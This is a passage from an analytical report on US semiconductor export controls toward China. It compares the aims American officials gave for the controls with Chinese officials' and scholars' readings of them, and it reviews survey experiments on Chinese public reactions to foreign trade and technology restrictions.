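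Sullivan used all three phrases again in April 2023 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he also replied directly to Beijing, saying the measures were not a "technology blockade" and would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance". As evidence, he cited the previous year's record trade between the two countries.

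Washington could have made most of these statements whatever its intentions, though the promise about the military balance is a slightly stronger signal. Critics could cite that promise if Washington later restricted something with no plausible military use, so Sullivan had constrained the government a little.

The two positions are compatible in principle, because a government could keep the yard small by protecting only a few technologies and still seek an enormous lead in each. But the September speech called leadership in three families of technology, computing, biotechnology and clean energy, a national security imperative, and together they make a large yard. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". Anyone who believes that can sincerely call a control military in purpose even if it holds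 back most of China's technology industry, so the narrow and broad readings would then justify much the same rules.

### Raimondo's race

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke more bluntly at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023. She said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we gonna let them catch up." She argued that a country cannot defend itself without the most competitive economy in the world. The organisers published a recording as *The Honorable Gina M. Raimondo* (2023), and Breaking Defense's *'Game on'* (2023) quotes her remarks at length.

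This is the plainest official statement of the broad reading, since it treats China's catching up as the danger and economic strength as part of defence. Raimondo also gave a military reason, comparing AI chips in the wrong hands to a deadly weapon. She said Commerce had moved from listing companies to restricting whole classes of technology for a whole country because listing them one by one had become a game of "whack-a-mole", with China able to set up new firms. That supports Kot's explanation of the country-wide ban.

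Raimondo had a reason to sound fierce, because she was asking Congress for more money for BIS and lawmakers were in the audience. She compared the bureau's $200 million budget to the price of a few fighter jets. Chip executives were also there, and Martin reports in *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (2023) that she acknowledged their lost revenue and told them, "Such is life."

### Chips and magnets

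The Trump administration began to discuss the controls together with trade. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and it also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. When the administration relented on the H20 in July, officials said for the first time that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip, according to *Back to the Future*, an analysis Rhodium Group published that month.

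Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the government had allowed H20 exports in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. But weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that the government would not trade chips for rare earths. Either the policy changed in between or one of them described it wrongly. A purpose that officials announce three months after a decision is also poor evidence of why they made it.

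Lutnick gave another reason on CNBC on 15 July. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them, as Rabello (2025) reports in *Lutnick: Seeking to Get China Developers 'Addicted' to US Stack*. China would get only the "fourth best" chip. The reasoning, according to Rhodium, is that if American companies stayed out, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would have the Chinese market to itself and could use the profits to compete abroad.

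These remarks are hard to classify. The sale is transactional, but Lutnick's stated aim of keeping China dependent on American technology fits the broad reading. He had changed the method from withholding chips to selling inferior ones.

The government has also sought revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from the AI chips it let them sell there, and in December Trump asked for 25% when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there. Taking a share of sales doesn't keep chips out of weapons laboratories, so these terms are the clearest support for the transactional reading.

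Rhodium distinguishes foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip and AI development, from transactional controls, which are meant to be traded away in negotiations. Its main example of foundational controls is the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. An example of a transactional control is the restriction on chip design software that Washington imposed during the 2025 trade dispute and lifted within weeks. Rhodium expected the equipment controls to survive even if chip sales resumed, because a company competing with Huawei in China would want Huawei's suppliers to stay short of equipment.

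If Rhodium is right, Beijing should learn more about lasting American aims from the controls Washington refuses to trade than from those it trades away. But a control that looks foundational may still be traded later. Biden's officials had long insisted that technology controls were outside any negotiation, and Rhodium could not say with confidence whether the H20 ban had been foundational.

### Whether bargaining costs credibility

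CSIS argues that this bargaining has damaged the controls. Governments used to adjust export controls only when an adversary changed its behaviour, when technology reduced the risk or when a new threat appeared. In 2025 Washington restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security, only to gain leverage. In June it agreed to lift its newest controls and allow H20 sales, and China agreed to license rare-earth exports. CSIS says that rivals and allies now have reason to doubt that any American control serves security, and that allies will hesitate to copy a restriction that Washington may trade away a month later, leaving their own companies to bear the cost.

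The argument is persuasive about allies, whose cooperation depends on believing the stated purpose. It applies less well to Beijing, which, as CSIS notes, saw the controls as economic coercion from the beginning and so had little faith in the stated purpose to lose. Trading a control away also shows that Washington can lift one, and Pauly's work suggests that a target must believe that controls can be lifted before it will comply.

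Washington relaxed the H20 rule in exchange for magnets, which suggests to Beijing that it can win relief by applying pressure elsewhere. The concession would have supported the narrow reading if Washington had made it because China had found a convincing way to keep chips out of military hands. A defender of the bargain could answer that magnets are also a security interest, since American missile guidance systems contain them.

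### Divisions in Washington

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. By 19 November 2026 the bill had entered negotiations over the annual defence package, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026). Other bills would extend the controls to rented computing power or require chipmakers to verify where their chips are. Writing the restrictions into law would make them look more foundational and leave a president with fewer concessions to offer Beijing.

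The House Foreign Affairs Committee also published figures on BIS's approvals. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had authorised exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. Not every approved sale necessarily went through. The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

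On the narrow reading, Washington should have refused these buyers. BIS replied that its January rule sets significant security conditions on each licence. Some experts think the Pentagon's list is the mistake. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, describes the four as large private companies that serve consumers. He notes that the Pentagon withdrew an updated list in February 2026 under White House pressure.

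The cabinet quarrelled in public in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China obtain advanced chips. Bessent said that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). He also said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Eleven months earlier, Trump had personally announced the sale to China of the H200, the H100's successor.

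Trump's own remarks that month varied. In Shenzhen he told Fox News that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, because by then "they'll have something else", according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). That is the sliding scale Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and did not mind selling none. Asked whether he might ease the bans, he spoke of "a very comprehensive deal with China", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). On the same day Bessent said the proper restrictions were now in place. By 3 December Trump was saying that China should not have the technology in two forthcoming Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell*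 (2026).

### Audiences and afterthoughts

Nearly all these statements had an American audience, and the reasons officials gave varied with the people in front of them.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Stated aim | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Sullivan | Technology conference | The largest possible lead | Broad |
| October 2022 | BIS | Exporters and the public | Keep chips from weapons, intelligence and surveillance programmes | Narrow |
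| October 2022, April 2023 | Sullivan | Foreign policy and economic specialists | Guard a few technologies of military importance | Narrow |
| December 2023 | Raimondo | Defence officials, lawmakers, chip executives | Stop China from catching up | Broad |
| July 2025 | Lutnick | Business television | Keep Chinese developers dependent; obtain magnets | Broad aim, transactional means |
| November 2026 | Trump | Fox News, White House reporters | Sell older chips only; reach a wider deal | Transactional |

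Raimondo and Lutnick each had a domestic reason to exaggerate hostility toward China, just as Sullivan had a diplomatic reason to play it down. Raimondo was trying to win a budget, and Lutnick was defending a sale that critics in Congress thought too generous. Telling those critics that the chips would make China dependent was a good way to make the sale sound tough. The harsher remarks are therefore not necessarily more honest, even though an official gains nothing in Beijing by making them.

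Officials also disagree about what the controls are for. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, who says that export controls were not designed to preserve American technological dominance, although Raimondo had announced an aim close to that. Beijing cannot resolve such a conflict by deciding who is sincere, because each official may be sincerely describing a different part of the government.

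Officials also cannot always know where a policy will end. In its first rule, BIS asked the public whether a "broader or different scope of control" was warranted, so it had not settled the limits. Trump made his forecast about Blackwell sales conditional on still being in office, and his term ends in January 2029.

### Whether the yard grew

Outsiders can compare Sullivan's promise of a small yard with the rules, which they can't do with the other statements. Triolo argues that the promise failed almost at once. By treating computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, officials brought whole supply chains into the yard. They also never settled what "advanced" meant. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The 2022 rule set the threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres,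 when leading factories were already at 7 and 5. Officials then changed the limits for AI chips in October 2023 and again in April 2025.

The reply is that Washington had to move the limits because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit under them. Raimondo said in 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that still allowed China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Martin notes that Nvidia responded to that autumn's revision of the limits with three more chips for the Chinese market.

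For the 2023 revision the reply is largely right, since BIS mostly restored the original fence by closing the gap that Nvidia had used.

The reply works less well for the H20. Nvidia had cut that chip's computing power so far that it was poorly suited to training large models, which had been the concern in 2022. According to Triolo, American officials came to worry about the H20 because it was ideal for inference, the running of finished models, which had become more important. Chinese businesses need inference to use AI at all, so restricting it affects much more of the civilian economy than restricting training does. Within three months, officials were prepared to trade away the H20 control.

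Redesigned chips cannot explain why Washington also expanded the controls on memory and added more companies to the Entity List. CSIS counts an average of 50 Chinese additions a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, though it cautions that BIS listed many of them for helping Russia evade sanctions. In 2026 the H200 rule narrowed the chip controls, and the November rule on overseas data centres widened them again.

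The controls can also reach further without any new rule, because ordinary chips improve every year and a fixed threshold comes to cover a larger share of what businesses want to buy. After Sullivan gave up the sliding scale, Washington could have kept its list of protected technologies as short as he promised and still affected more of China's economy each year.

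## How Chinese officials and experts read the controls

The Chinese government rejected the narrow reading within about a day of the first rule. Asked about the new controls on 8 October 2022, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to "maintain its sci-tech hegemony". Mao added that the policy would also hurt American companies and could not hold back China's development. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022), contains no mention by Mao of missiles or the other military uses that BIS had listed. Two days later, Ma (2022) reported in the state-owned China Daily article *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony* that officials and experts saw the rule as part of a systematic push to contain China's rise in technology.

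Officials could hardly have studied a long technical rule so quickly. They probably interpreted it through their existing view of the United States, and Xi Jinping's later remarks suggest that they had held this view for several years.

### Xi on containment

Xi made the accusation himself on 6 March 2023, at the annual session of China's national political advisory body. He told business representatives that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" against China. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, give this translation and call the remark unusual because Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public.

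Xi did not mention chips. He was looking back over the five years since the Communist Party's 2017 congress, according to the Chinese text in CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023). The chip rule came only at the end of that period, so most of what he had in mind must have happened earlier. If Xi already believed that China was being contained, the chip controls would have confirmed that belief more than they changed it.

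He also had domestic reasons to say it. He listed containment alongside the pandemic and a weakening economy as difficulties China had overcome, and he asked private companies to do more for the country's technological self-reliance. Blaming foreigners for a hard few years could help a leader whether or not he believed the charge.

An English summary published below the Chinese text includes Xi's figure for economic growth but omits the sentence about containment. The omission suggests that he was addressing a Chinese audience rather than complaining to Washington, which makes the remark somewhat better evidence of his beliefs than a diplomatic protest would be. But Chinese officials know that foreign correspondents read Chinese, and the Wall Street Journal reported the sentence the same day.

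Xi explicitly tied export controls to containment when he met Joe Biden near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the account published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says he objected to export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions. He said that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development" and deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. By saying "nothing but", he ruled out a military motive. He also made the complaint about rights as well as trade by invoking the right to development, which the United Nations proclaimed in 1986.

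The same document records Biden's reply that the United States did not seek to contain or suppress China's development. It also records that the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, at the same meeting where Xi stated the broad reading in its strongest form.

According to the official text in Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone*, Xi told Biden on 2 April 2024 that American measures against Chinese trade and technology were creating risks rather than "de-risking", the term Western governments use for reducing their dependence on China without cutting ties. He said China's door would stay open if the United States wanted cooperation, but China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States insisted on containing Chinese high technology. In Pauly's terms this was a complete threat, with a demand, a punishment and an assurance,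 although Xi left all three vague.

Xi's public tone towards Donald Trump has been much warmer. In May 2026 the two leaders adopted "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" as a new description of the relationship, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day BIS's rule on overseas data centres took effect. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), does not mention chips, export controls or containment. In it, Xi asks the two sides to address each other's economic concerns, guard against the dangers of AI and keep it under human control.

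Xi had not necessarily changed his mind. Two days earlier his foreign ministry had accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. Official summaries of meetings are selective, so he may have raised the new rule in private. He may also have seen little point in blaming Trump for it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that officials in Beijing attribute the November controls partly to divisions inside the administration, and that this gives China a reason to protect its relationship with Trump. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes her as saying that "Trump is Xi's best option".

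That is one outsider's account of what Chinese officials think. If it is accurate, Beijing no longer treats the United States as a single actor with a single aim. It may believe that some US officials have broad aims and that it can work with others.

### The ministries' vocabulary

Chinese officials have repeated two charges since the first weeks of the controls. On 14 October 2022, Mao accused the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security and of abusing export controls, as Xinhua's *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices* (2022) reports. China's commerce ministry repeated both charges against the October 2023 revision, according to Business Today's *China accuses US of abusing export control on semiconductors* (2023), and against the December 2024 package, according to iChongqing's *China Firmly Opposes U.S. Semiconductor Export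 Control Measures* (2024). The foreign and commerce ministries both made the charges again in November 2026.

Accusing a government of overstretching a concept implies that the concept has a proper limit, so the charge leaves open that some export controls might be legitimate. China has export controls of its own and would have trouble arguing that none are. But these statements don't specify the limit or which chips Washington could reasonably withhold.

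The ministries have changed the accusations they put beside these two phrases.

| Date | Ministry | Further charges |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Foreign | Maintaining "sci-tech hegemony" |
| October 2022 | Commerce | "Technological bullying" |
| October 2023 | Commerce | "Unilateral bullying" |
| December 2024 | Commerce | Saying one thing and doing another; economic coercion |
| May 2025 | Commerce | Using controls to contain and suppress China; violating international law |
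| October 2025 | Commerce | Long-arm jurisdiction |
| November 2026 | Foreign | Economic coercion; long-arm jurisdiction; breaking common understandings |
| November 2026 | Commerce | Departing from the consensus between the two presidents |

"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to people and companies outside its territory. China's Ministry of Commerce used the term with the two older phrases in one sentence of *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, a protest against additions to the Entity List. The term describes BIS's foreign direct product rules fairly accurately.

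The complaint in December 2024 was that Washington was insincere, saying one thing and doing another. By then American officials had been promising a small yard for two years while BIS kept extending the controls. The complaint in November 2026 was that Washington had broken a promise. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said the new rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry measured the rule against what the two presidents had agreed.

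Accusing Washington of breaking an agreement about chips implies that it might have kept the agreement, which a country bent on hegemony would have no reason to do. The new charge also separates Trump from the officials who wrote the rule, much as Garcia Herrero describes. A few statements are limited evidence, though, and the older language has not disappeared. In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry condemned proposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies as "AI hegemonism", according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

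### What a protest reveals

Official protests are also signals, but most take little effort to send. Even if Chinese leaders privately accepted that the United States was worried only about weapons, they would still want the chips. Protesting might win them some relief, discourage other governments from adopting similar rules and show Chinese companies that the state was defending them. Leaders who sincerely believed that the United States wanted to contain China would protest for the same reasons. If Beijing would almost certainly protest in either case, an outside observer learns almost nothing about its beliefs from the protests.

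The wording of a protest reveals a little more than the fact that Beijing protested, but it has the same problem. Accusing a superpower of bullying wins Beijing more sympathy abroad than disputing how BIS classifies a chip, so Beijing would probably make the broader accusation whatever it believed.

Beijing's reactions to concessions may be more revealing. In October 2022 the commerce ministry called the new controls "technological bullying" but in the same statement welcomed the American decision to remove nine Chinese organisations from the Unverified List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (2022). BIS puts foreign companies on that list when it has been unable to check how they handle American goods. The ministry said the removals showed that the two sides could find solutions that benefited both.

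A company can leave the Unverified List once BIS is satisfied with its conduct, whereas the country-wide chip rule has no such exit. Beijing praised Washington for removing nine organisations from the list. The ministry may only have wanted to encourage more removals, but it still distinguished between the two controls in the week when it had most reason to condemn all American export controls together.

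### What scholars are free to say

Chinese scholars disagree in public, but within political limits. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prudent experts generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that well-known figures sometimes repeat a message when told to. Experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a position. The essay gives weight to speeches and articles that appeared only in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, because these are unlikely to be attempts to mislead foreigners.

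The same reasoning applies to chips. Xi has told an American president directly that stifling Chinese technology is containment, so a Chinese scholar who publicly endorsed the narrow reading would be contradicting him. Scholars' failure to endorse it is therefore weak evidence of their private opinions. The leadership has left them more room to disagree about whether the controls should affect cooperation on AI safety, so their differences on that question are more informative.

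Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a detailed plan for joint work on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The plan, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun 2026), never mentions chip controls. Sun starts from the two governments' November 2024 understanding that humans must always control nuclear weapons. He wants to bring Britain, France and Russia into it and then extend it to other powerful strategic weapons. Outside the military field, he suggests joint work on the loss of control over advanced AI, its use by terrorists and its effects on employment. He acknowledges that technological competition has intensified, and hopes the two countries will come to see each other as sharing a risk as well as competing.

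Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the same centre, thinks technology restrictions make cooperation harder but do not rule it out. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published that month, Xiao (2026) warned that excessive "securitisation" of technology, meaning treating it as a matter of national security, deepens mistrust. She argued that if governments see every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, they will find it politically difficult to cooperate on safety just when they most need to.

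Xiao also argues that policies that increase mistrust make AI accidents more dangerous. An AI system may malfunction in a way that looks like a cyberattack, and the affected government may have little time to find out which it was. If that government already assumes hostile intentions, it is more likely to retaliate for an accident.

By September Xiao was asking governments to avoid "additional rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue". She asked only about the timing of new measures, not for Washington to remove existing ones, which suggests she thought cooperation was possible despite the controls. In November BIS announced its rule on overseas data centres as Trump set out for Shenzhen, which was roughly what she had advised against.

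Xiao also gently criticised her own government in that article. She wrote that Beijing had called for substantive technical talks but had not publicly set out its objectives, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda. This criticism suggests that the article does more than restate the official position.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, is the most cautious of the three. In an August 2026 interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, which the centre later translated as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she said that cooperation was necessary but "expectations should not be set too high". She did not expect advanced chips, models' core capabilities, training data or military uses of AI to become the focus of cooperation soon.

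Cai still sees substantial room for cooperation on dangers that cross borders, that no country can handle alone, and that the two sides can address without opening up their most sensitive technology. She considers it most urgent to prevent AI from causing military miscalculation, and wants both sides to affirm human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. She also suggests common methods for testing models and a system for reporting serious accidents. On this view, the controls mark an area that negotiators should avoid, and the two countries can cooperate outside it.

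Other experts have called for cooperation in more general terms. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 digest, reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged joint work on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference that February. A month earlier, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for official AI talks to resume. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published after the May summit by Cai's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan, said the meeting had helped to put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. Jiang Tianjiao, another Fudan scholar, joined Xiao and Sun on a Tsinghua podcast during the summit. The programme notes for CISS's *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026) include a discussion of shared AI risks "under the shadow of chip export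 controls".

None of these experts argues that the controls bar safety cooperation, but they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Most of them work on AI governance or diplomacy, attend meetings with Americans and have a professional interest in more such meetings. English-language digests of Chinese views on AI safety also tend to feature people who care about AI safety. A Chinese general or chip executive who thought safety cooperation pointless would have less reason to write about it, and foreigners would be less likely to translate what they wrote.

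Language may also explain part of the difference between the three. Sun and Xiao wrote in English, during or before talks they wanted to succeed, while Cai was speaking in Chinese to Chinese readers. Her interview deserves more weight for that reason, and she has the lowest expectations of the three. The digest attributes similar conditions to an article she published in May, however, so her caution is probably not just put on for a domestic audience.

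### How far any Chinese source accepts the narrow reading

None of these officials or scholars fully accepts the narrow reading. Cai comes closest, but she accepts it only for part of the American government.

Cai divides American policy into three stages. In Trump's first term, Washington targeted particular companies and transactions, such as Huawei's purchases of American technology. Under Biden, it identified what advanced AI depends on, including chip design, manufacturing, software tools and high-bandwidth memory, and restricted these one after another. The target became, in her words, "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated". In Trump's second term, the United States has also tried to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI, and Cai sees a more pronounced "commercial and political transactionalism" in its decisions.

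According to Cai, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies consider whether a technology would help modernise China's military, and they prefer to restrict it in advance even if it has great commercial value. The Commerce Department also has to consider whether a restriction would make American companies lose markets and speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Cai warns against sorting the departments into hawks and doves, because their priorities differ and their positions vary by issue.

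She therefore finds support in Washington for all three readings: a military concern in the Pentagon, a broad aim in the design of Biden's rules, and bargaining under Trump. She also sees a stable consensus that China is America's most important competitor in AI, and says Americans argue about how to compete and what losses to accept. A Chinese official who accepted this analysis would not expect satisfying the Pentagon to end the controls, because other departments would have their own reasons for keeping them.

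Much of Cai's account matches what American officials such as Gina Raimondo and analysts such as Rhodium Group have said. Most of the evidence for the broad reading comes from American sources, so a Chinese reader can reach it without being paranoid or swayed by propaganda.

Cai is also less confident than Chinese spokespeople that the controls will fail. She cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, as proof that restrictions have not kept Chinese developers from approaching the frontier. But she calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck and says that foreign pressure does not automatically make an industry stronger. In her account, pressure raises costs at first and encourages substitution later, and it may leave China further behind if companies duplicate one another's work. Because she qualifies the official line on effectiveness in an interview for domestic readers,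 she is probably also giving her real opinion of American aims.

### Arms control and the stronger side

According to many American accounts, Chinese military writers see arms control as a form of struggle in which stronger powers use agreements to protect their advantages. These accounts come from the other side of the argument, so they are weaker evidence of Chinese views than what Chinese officials and scholars have published under their own names.

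Beijing has expressed this idea publicly before. In 1963 the Chinese government denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed all nuclear tests except those underground, as an attempt by the nuclear powers to consolidate their monopoly. China tested its first bomb the following year. In 1992 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favours existing nuclear powers at least as much but counts China among them. Beijing's attitude to a treaty has thus depended partly on whether the treaty would place China among the favoured powers.

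Cai expressed a milder form of the same suspicion about AI in the conditions she set out in May 2026. The digest quotes her as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into systems of risk assessment or technology review that the United States alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as a general justification for restricting civilian AI, cloud services and scientific exchange, and wanted developing countries to help make the rules. In her view, Washington could use a safety agreement to get China's consent to the kind of restrictions it already imposes through export controls.

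An example with invented figures shows why the controls would matter to a negotiator who thinks this way. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2. A freeze at these levels would preserve an American lead of five to one, and China would have good reason to call it a trick. A common ceiling of 8 units looks much fairer, because the United States would have to cut back while China could quadruple its compute. But if export controls stopped China at 4 units, the United States would keep a lead of two to one under a treaty that set the same limit for both countries. China would be better off than before, but it could reach the ceiling only with American permission or with chips of its own, so it would have reason to ask for relief from the controls before accepting any limit on compute.

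The Chinese proposals of 2026 avoid such limits. Sun, Xiao and Cai suggest statements of principle, emergency contacts, shared testing methods and reports of accidents, none of which would require either government to count the other's chips. Sun explains this caution most directly. He does not expect much openness soon about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities because they are so sensitive, and he cites difficulties with verification and a persistent lack of trust in arms control. He advises the two governments to build on principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks.

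Sun does not blame the chip controls for this lack of trust or treat arms control as a trap. He dismisses a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic and says both sides should consider the possible benefits of using AI there. He would instead divide those systems into the steps by which a government deploys nuclear weapons and decides to use them, identify the danger AI poses at each step, and look for limits both sides could accept.

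The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, made a more ambitious argument in an essay that the digest also summarises: only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules for AI. It saw China as one of the two powers that would write an agreement, and from that position arms control looks less like a tool the strong use against the weak.

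## Surveys and experiments on reactions to restrictions

In a survey experiment, researchers give a piece of information to randomly chosen respondents and withhold it from the rest, so any systematic difference between the two groups' answers comes from the information. Researchers have used this method in China to study reactions to American tariffs and technology sanctions. Respondents have less reason than a ministry to exaggerate their objections, but they are members of the public and do not make policy.

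### American tariffs and Chinese opinion

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three survey experiments in China between April 2019 and May 2021. Each surveyed about 3,000 people through an online crowdsourcing service. Respondents were younger and better educated than the average citizen. They rated how China should change its trade barriers, from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). Some first read a reminder that the United States had raised its own barriers.

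| Fieldwork | Average support for open trade without the reminder | Change with the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

The reminder had much the same effect under Trump and Biden, and in calm and tense periods. In summer 2019, Steinberg and Tan told one group that Washington had raised barriers against all its main trading partners, and another that it had hit China hardest while sparing others. Average support was 3.64 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If the Chinese public reacts to chip controls the same way, it may not care much whether Washington singles China out.

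Among people who saw no reminder, support for open trade also fell by about two points between the first two surveys, roughly three times the effect of the reminder. In May 2019, between those surveys, the Trump administration raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25% and put Huawei on the Entity List. The largest fall in support therefore followed both a tariff increase and an export control, and their effects cannot be separated. The two surveys also questioned different people. Steinberg and Tan still found the fall after adjusting for age, income and similar traits, but the respondents may have differed in ways the surveys did not measure.

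State propaganda does not explain the results well. Coverage of trade in the Communist Party's main newspaper varied greatly between the surveys, but the effect of the reminder stayed about the same. In most of the tests, people who followed the news closely reacted no more strongly than others. Argentines reacted similarly. In a survey of 1,216 people in December 2019, days after Trump announced tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium, a reminder of the tariffs cut the share who favoured freer trade by 7.6 percentage points.

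### Retaliation and a general loss of openness

Steinberg and Tan distinguish two motives for this reaction. Direct reciprocity means treating a country as it has treated you, so a Chinese citizen who hears of American barriers wants barriers against American goods. Generalised reciprocity means becoming less cooperative with everyone after one country treats you badly. People may feel resentful, conclude that nobody follows the rules any more, or decide that depending on foreigners is dangerous.

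To separate the motives, the 2021 survey also asked about trade with the United States specifically. The reminder lowered support for that trade by 0.17 points, compared with 0.90 for trade in general. Steinberg and Tan then estimated how much of the general fall ran through attitudes to the United States. Each extra point of support for trade with the United States went with 0.45 points more support for trade in general, so:

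fall due to attitudes to the United States = 0.17 × 0.45 ≈ 0.08 points

share of the total = 0.08 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 9%

Steinberg and Tan interpret the remaining 91% as a sign of generalised reciprocity. This is a generous reading, because the 91% includes everything that attitudes to the United States do not explain. Support for trade with the United States was also already only 2.6 out of 10 without any reminder, so a desire to retaliate could not have lowered it much further. The question about the United States came after the general one, which may have weakened the measured link. Steinberg and Tan calculate that even a large distortion of this kind would leave direct reciprocity accounting for less than 40% of the effect.

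Xi reasoned along these lines in 2018, when he said that rising protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach". If the same motive applies to AI, American controls could make Chinese people warier of international agreements, even those in which Washington has little part. Steinberg and Tan did not test this, but they name climate change and global health as fields where other researchers might look for such a spillover.

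### Reminders about technology

The two surveys of 2019 each included a parallel experiment on high technology. Steinberg and Tan reminded some respondents of American restrictions on high-technology products, and these respondents were "much less likely" than the others to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. Such restrictions resemble chip controls more closely than tariffs do, but the surveys predate the chip rules by three years. The experiments also measured support for cooperation with companies, and someone who does not favour that might still want a hotline between governments.

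*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reports a randomised online experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies and strengthened their belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI. Men and university graduates were more likely to react this way, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the probable reason.

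People in this experiment responded to foreign pressure by offering to help Chinese industry, even if it meant losing some privacy. A person could do that while believing Washington was worried only about weapons, because a chip shortage hurts Chinese companies whatever its cause. Neither technology experiment asked respondents what they thought the United States wanted.

### Power, restraint and belief in promises

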